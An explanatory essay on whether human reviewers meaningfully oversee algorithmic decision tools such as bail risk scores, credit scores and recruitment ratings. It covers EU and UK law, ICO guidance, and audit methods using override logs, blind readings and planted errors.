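Many courts give judges a prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime or miss a hearing if released. Simulations suggested that following these predictions could sharply reduce the number of people in jail. Fogliato and colleagues report that studies of real courts, including one by Stevenson and Doleac, have rarely found such reductions, and that researchers attribute this largely to wide differences in how often judges follow the predictions.

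A small average effect could therefore reflect some judges following the score closely while others disregarded it, or the same judge following it for some defendants and not for others. Albright's earlier work on Kentucky, which both Fogliato and colleagues and Cheng and Chouldechova describe, found both kinds of variation. Judges in counties with a larger white population were more likely to follow lenient recommendations. Judges also overrode a recommendation for bail without a cash payment more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

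An override rate for the whole state would combine the two groups of defendants and hide this difference. Cheng and Chouldechova cite a similar finding by Skeem and colleagues, in which risk information led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants but not to affluent ones.

Researchers can also separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. In Albright's later study of Kentucky, judges already had the risk predictions when the state added recommendations, so a change in their decisions probably came from the recommendations.

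Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and colleagues (2012) of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of human error. Judges became more lenient on average when an error made the recommended sentence for a violent offense too short, but tended to discount the recommendation when an error made it too long. They may have been better at recognizing excessive recommendations, but a preference for shorter sentences would produce the same pattern even if they noticed none of the errors.

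## How regulators and auditors use override rates

Regulators can seldom choose at random who sees a risk score, so an override log may be the only record available when they ask whether an organization's staff still make its decisions. In Europe, the answer can determine whether those decisions were lawful.

### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data-protection authority, lists three exceptions: the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law explicitly allows it. According to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber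 Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), two of these exceptions explicitly require that people can contest the decision with a human.

An organization can avoid these rules by having a person make the decision, but only if that person does more than pass on the output. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. Bank employees formally decided who got a loan, but Barot writes that the Court still found that there was an automated decision because the employees always relied on the score and never contested it. On that reading, the absence of overrides would be decisive. The Court's own test was whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. This test specifies no override rate and could also cover a lender that occasionally departs from the score.

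The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports a fine over drivers whose accounts Uber automatically suspended or permanently deactivated between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed and, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. Override rates matter more in cases where somebody clicked "approve" than in this one, which is about whether a person took part at all.

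The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the Act's data-protection reforms took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision is significant, Article 22C requires organizations to give people information about it and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

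EU law prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. UK law now generally permits them with safeguards, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. If a firm's reviewers only rubber-stamp decisions, the firm may have had no right to make them under EU law, while under UK law they may have been decisions it could have made lawfully by telling people about them and offering a review.

Police forces in the UK are subject to the same test under a separate part of the Data Protection Act. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended, also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. A computed risk score is a form of profiling, so an officer's heavy reliance on one would be evidence against meaningful involvement, though not conclusive evidence.

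### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Barot's summary, overseers must be able to detect errors, depart from the output or interrupt the system, and must be aware of biases such as excessive trust. Article 14 sets no override rate.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and some policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

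Article 14 is mainly about what overseers are able to do. A police officer with good training, a clear screen and a working override button could have everything the article requires and still confirm every score without reading it.

### Override logs and mystery shopping

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives the most detailed advice on what to record. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO expects organizations to log when reviewers override AI decisions and why. It also expects manageable caseloads, trained reviewers and reports to senior management on how the system performs in tests.

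A log of overrides alone would omit acceptances, which are the hardest decisions to interpret because a reviewer who accepts an output leaves no reason. In the same guidance, the ICO asks organizations to log human review decisions and the considerations behind them. If an organization does this for acceptances too, an auditor can check whether the recorded reasons include facts that the system did not supply.

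The ICO lists as optional "mystery shopping exercises" in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI", to ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful. Taken literally, this means reviewers would get the misleading information only after disagreeing. That would test whether they stand by their view under pressure, but it would miss reviewers who never disagree, whom an auditor most needs to test. The ICO may instead mean a planted error that the reviewer sees from the start.

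### Rejected candidates in recruitment

In March 2026, the ICO published findings on automated recruitment. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* says the regulator spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making solely automated decisions.

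One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green and also shows their answers to its questions. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on green candidates, looks at some amber ones and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject them.

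An overall override rate could easily hide this. Suppose 40 candidates are green, 60 are amber and 100 are red, and the employer treats green as a recommendation to advance and red as a recommendation to reject. The manager reads the green applications carefully, turns down 12 and rejects all the red candidates. The overall rate is 12 out of 140, or about 9%, but it is 30% for green and zero for red. An auditor should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of output, especially the kind that harms people.

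Even the zero would not prove the ICO's point by itself, because the red candidates might all have been unsuitable. The ICO relied on evidence of how managers worked, including that they were unlikely to look at the scores or responses of low-scoring candidates. It accepts that involvement is meaningful when a recruiter reviews every score, profile and set of responses, weighs them against other material such as CVs, and then decides. A recruiter could meet this standard and still agree with every score.

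The ICO asks whether somebody could influence the result for each applicant. Helping to design the tool does not count, because that work happens long before any decision about a particular candidate. An employer who carefully chooses how much weight a tool gives to adaptability controls the policy, but that choice alone does not meet the ICO's test.

The findings also cast doubt on what organizations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The assessment suggests that few firms report automated decision-making because many systems keep some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study also thought they had human involvement. Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026) reports that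 the ICO wrote to 16 organizations it thought were probably breaking the rules.

### The draft guidance

The ICO published draft updated guidance on automated decisions on March 31, 2026. The consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026). Mondaq reported that the final version was due in the summer, but in August Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching* still described it as expected later in the year. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, should follow but is not expected to take effect until 2027.

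To decide whether human involvement is meaningful, the ICO asks whether a person has the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome, and whether they meaningfully consider the output before applying it. None of the draft's chapter on safeguards, the recruitment findings or the audit guidance specifies an override rate that would make human involvement meaningful.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which happens while an organization is making a decision, from human intervention, a review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. Each has its own rate of changed outcomes, and auditors should keep the two rates separate. The ICO says that if reviewers regularly change decisions after complaints, the system may be faulty.

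Suppose a lender's program automatically refuses 1,000 applications, 40 people ask for a review and reviewers reverse 20 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 50% of reviewed cases but 2% of all refusals. People with strong grounds are probably more likely to ask for a review, so the 50% rate can't be applied to the other 960. But many of those 960 may never have understood why the lender refused them. The ICO says spot checks cannot replace this kind of review, because the person affected has to be able to request it.

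### What a near-zero override rate proves

Some people treat a very low override rate as proof of rubber-stamping. Barot's account of SCHUFA comes close to this, as does Eticas' conclusion that Spanish police officers who keep 95% of VioGén's scores are delegating their agency.

The ICO has taken a more careful position. Its early advice, as described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), was that organizations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Those reviewers' decisions may then count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is therefore a reason to check whether a reviewer is assessing the outputs, but it does not by itself make the decisions solely automated.

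*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes a similar view. The paper is hosted by the Spanish data-protection authority but comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. It does not represent the Supervisor's policy. The paper notes that VioGén's high acceptance rate may reflect trust in the tool but also raises questions about whether officers exercise independent judgment. It suggests that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, organizations should presume the system is operating on its own and apply effective oversight.

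To interpret a near-zero override rate, an auditor needs at least a rough idea of how often reviewers would disagree with the system unaided, because people who check an accurate system will usually agree with it. If careful reviewers would override one output in 500, they would make no overrides in 1,000 cases about 14% of the time, so a record of zero would be unremarkable. If they would override three in 100, the chance of no overrides in 1,000 cases would be far below one in a billion.

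A low override rate is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate, especially where the auditor would expect more disagreement. Even a rate lower than careful reviewers would produce doesn't show whether the reviewers are doing anything wrong, or what it is. The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper reports, for example, that some local managers in Poland discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding the program that sorted unemployed people, because the managers feared scrutiny from above.

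Under the ICO's test, human involvement in those offices' decisions would not have been meaningful even if staff had read every file carefully, because someone who is not allowed to change a result has no real influence over it. An auditor who finds a ban on overrides can therefore reach a conclusion without measuring how carefully staff read the files. If there is no ban, the auditor has to find out whether staff ever disagree with a result and what happens when they do.

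High override rates need investigating too. People who reject a system's suggestions on principle, as some do in the studies Barot reviews, might satisfy a regulator who looked only at the overall rate.

### Override quotas

An organization worried about accusations of rubber-stamping might require its reviewers to override at least 5% of outputs. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases and would override 30 after reading them. To meet the target, the reviewer has to override another 20 that they would otherwise have accepted.

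Reviewers who need to raise their override rate can do so most easily in cases where nobody will object, such as by moving a score from 6 to 7 when the change doesn't affect what happens next. These token overrides harm no one but add no control. If every override changes the outcome, reviewers have to reverse decisions they agree with, which harms the people affected.

A quota also makes the log unreliable as evidence. Without one, a reviewer with no overrides would stand out from one with 30, but under a quota of 50 both would have 50. An auditor might still find signs of token overrides, such as a burst at the end of each month, changes that affect nothing, reversals a few days later, or the same reason given in the same words every time. But reviewers who know about these checks could spread out their overrides and vary the wording.

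A better rule would require a set number of blind readings, in which reviewers record their own answer before seeing the system's. Reviewers cannot meet a requirement of 20 a month by altering results, and a reviewer who agrees with the system in all 20 still meets it. Reviewers could still rush the readings, so a colleague should independently read some of the same files.

### An audit with blind readings and planted errors

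Suppose a company's log shows that reviewers accept 97% of a system's outputs. Auditors draw 200 cases at random, hide the outputs and ask the usual reviewers to decide. Their answers differ from the system's in 24 cases, or 12%.

The acceptance formula gives

d = (0.97 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) = 0.75

Reviewers working alone would differ from the system in about 12 cases out of 100, but they override it in only three when they can see its output, so about 75% of the expected disagreements disappear. The auditors also plant 30 wrong outputs among ordinary cases, and the reviewers catch 15.

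| Evidence | Result | 95% interval | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override log | 97% accepted | Narrow, if the log is long | Overrides are rare |
| Blind readings | 12% differ from the system | 8–17% | Reviewers would often disagree if working alone |
| Log and blind readings together | 75% of would-be disagreements vanish | 63–83% | The output changes many of the reviewers' answers |
| Planted errors | 15 of 30 caught | 33–67% | Reviewers examine at least some cases and act on what they find |

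The interval for the 75% treats the acceptance rate as exact and assumes that reviewers work as hard on a blind reading as on an ordinary case. If they take more care because auditors are watching, they may notice problems they would normally miss, and the 12% would overstate how often they disagree in daily work.

Some of the 24 disagreements may also be slips. The auditors could check by giving reviewers the same files a month later, again without the system's output. If reviewers changed their answers in eight of the 24, they did not hold those eight views firmly, and it would matter less that the output could change them.

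When disagreements disappear, auditors cannot tell from that alone whether reviewers were persuaded or gave way. The auditors could show reviewers the system's output in the 24 cases, ask for a final decision with reasons, and check whether the reasons refer to the file. If reviewers switched to the system's answer in 18 of the 24 cases, the switch fraction would also be 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 88%.

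The results for the planted errors are evidence against complete rubber-stamping. A reviewer who confirmed everything would catch none, and one who overrode 3% of outputs at random would catch about one. But in the 15 misses, reviewers may not have read the file, or may have noticed the error and deferred anyway. The catch rate also depends on how obvious the errors are. Reviewers may catch half of a set of glaring mistakes and still defer in most ordinary disagreements, which tend to concern closer cases.

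The average catch rate may hide large differences between reviewers, but it would be unfair to judge them individually on this evidence. If ten reviewers who normally catch half of all errors saw three planted errors each, each reviewer would have about a one in eight chance of missing all three. At least one of the ten would probably do so.

The results suggest that human involvement was meaningful in some decisions and missing in others. The ICO expects meaningful involvement in each decision about each candidate, so a good average does not make up for the decisions that lacked it. The auditors would next find out where those decisions cluster, for example among rejected applicants, late in a shift or in one overloaded team.

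### Sample sizes

With 30 planted errors, the catch rate is uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction. Reducing this to 10 points takes about 96 planted errors, and five points takes about 384. If training raises the reviewers' catch rate from 50% to 70%, the company needs about 93 planted errors before the training and another 93 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

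Blind readings need larger samples because disagreements are less common. With 1,000 readings instead of 200 and the same 12% disagreement rate, the estimated share of disagreements that vanish would be between about 70% and 79%.

Small samples are especially risky when an audit seems to clear the reviewers. If only six of the 200 blind readings had differed from the system, the disagreement rate would have been 3%, the same as the override rate, and no disagreements would have seemed to vanish. But the true disagreement rate could have been as high as 6.4%, in which case just over half of the disagreements would have vanished. Auditors therefore need more evidence to clear reviewers who accept nearly everything than to raise a concern about them.

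Auditors should also choose cases to suit the decision they are examining. If an employer rejects candidates mostly on red scores, a random sample of all applications may contain too few red ones for a separate estimate. Auditors can include more of them and then weight the results when calculating an overall figure.

### Errors in live cases

The European Data Protection Supervisor's paper recommends simulated anomalies to keep overseers alert, and gives airport security as an example. Threat Image Projection trains and tests staff who screen luggage by X-ray. It shows them fictional threats at unpredictable intervals, then tells them whether they spotted each one. This works well because the threat isn't really in anyone's luggage, so no passenger misses a flight if the software reveals the test as soon as the screener responds.

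Planting a false risk score about a real woman is more dangerous, because a wrong "low" might leave her without protection. A wrong "red" might keep a candidate from getting a job. In the audit above, reviewers missed half of the planted errors, so 15 wrong outputs would have taken effect unless somebody intercepted them. Planted errors also put inaccurate personal data in a live record, although the GDPR requires organizations to keep personal data accurate.

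The safest option is to put closed or invented cases in the reviewers' queue, because a missed error in one can't affect anyone. However, reviewers may recognize an old case or notice that an invented applicant has no telephone number, and realize they are being tested. If only live cases are realistic enough, a second person who knows about the error should hold the decision until it is corrected. The delay could do harm in an urgent case, so police reports of recent violence would be a poor choice.

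Auditors could reduce the danger by planting only errors in the safer direction, such as a "high" score for a woman whose file suggests little risk. That would show whether officers notice scores that are too high, but not whether they notice scores that are too low. Auditors also have to remove both kinds of planted error from the log afterwards. Otherwise the errors distort the override rate, and a company that retrains its system on past decisions could include them in the training data.
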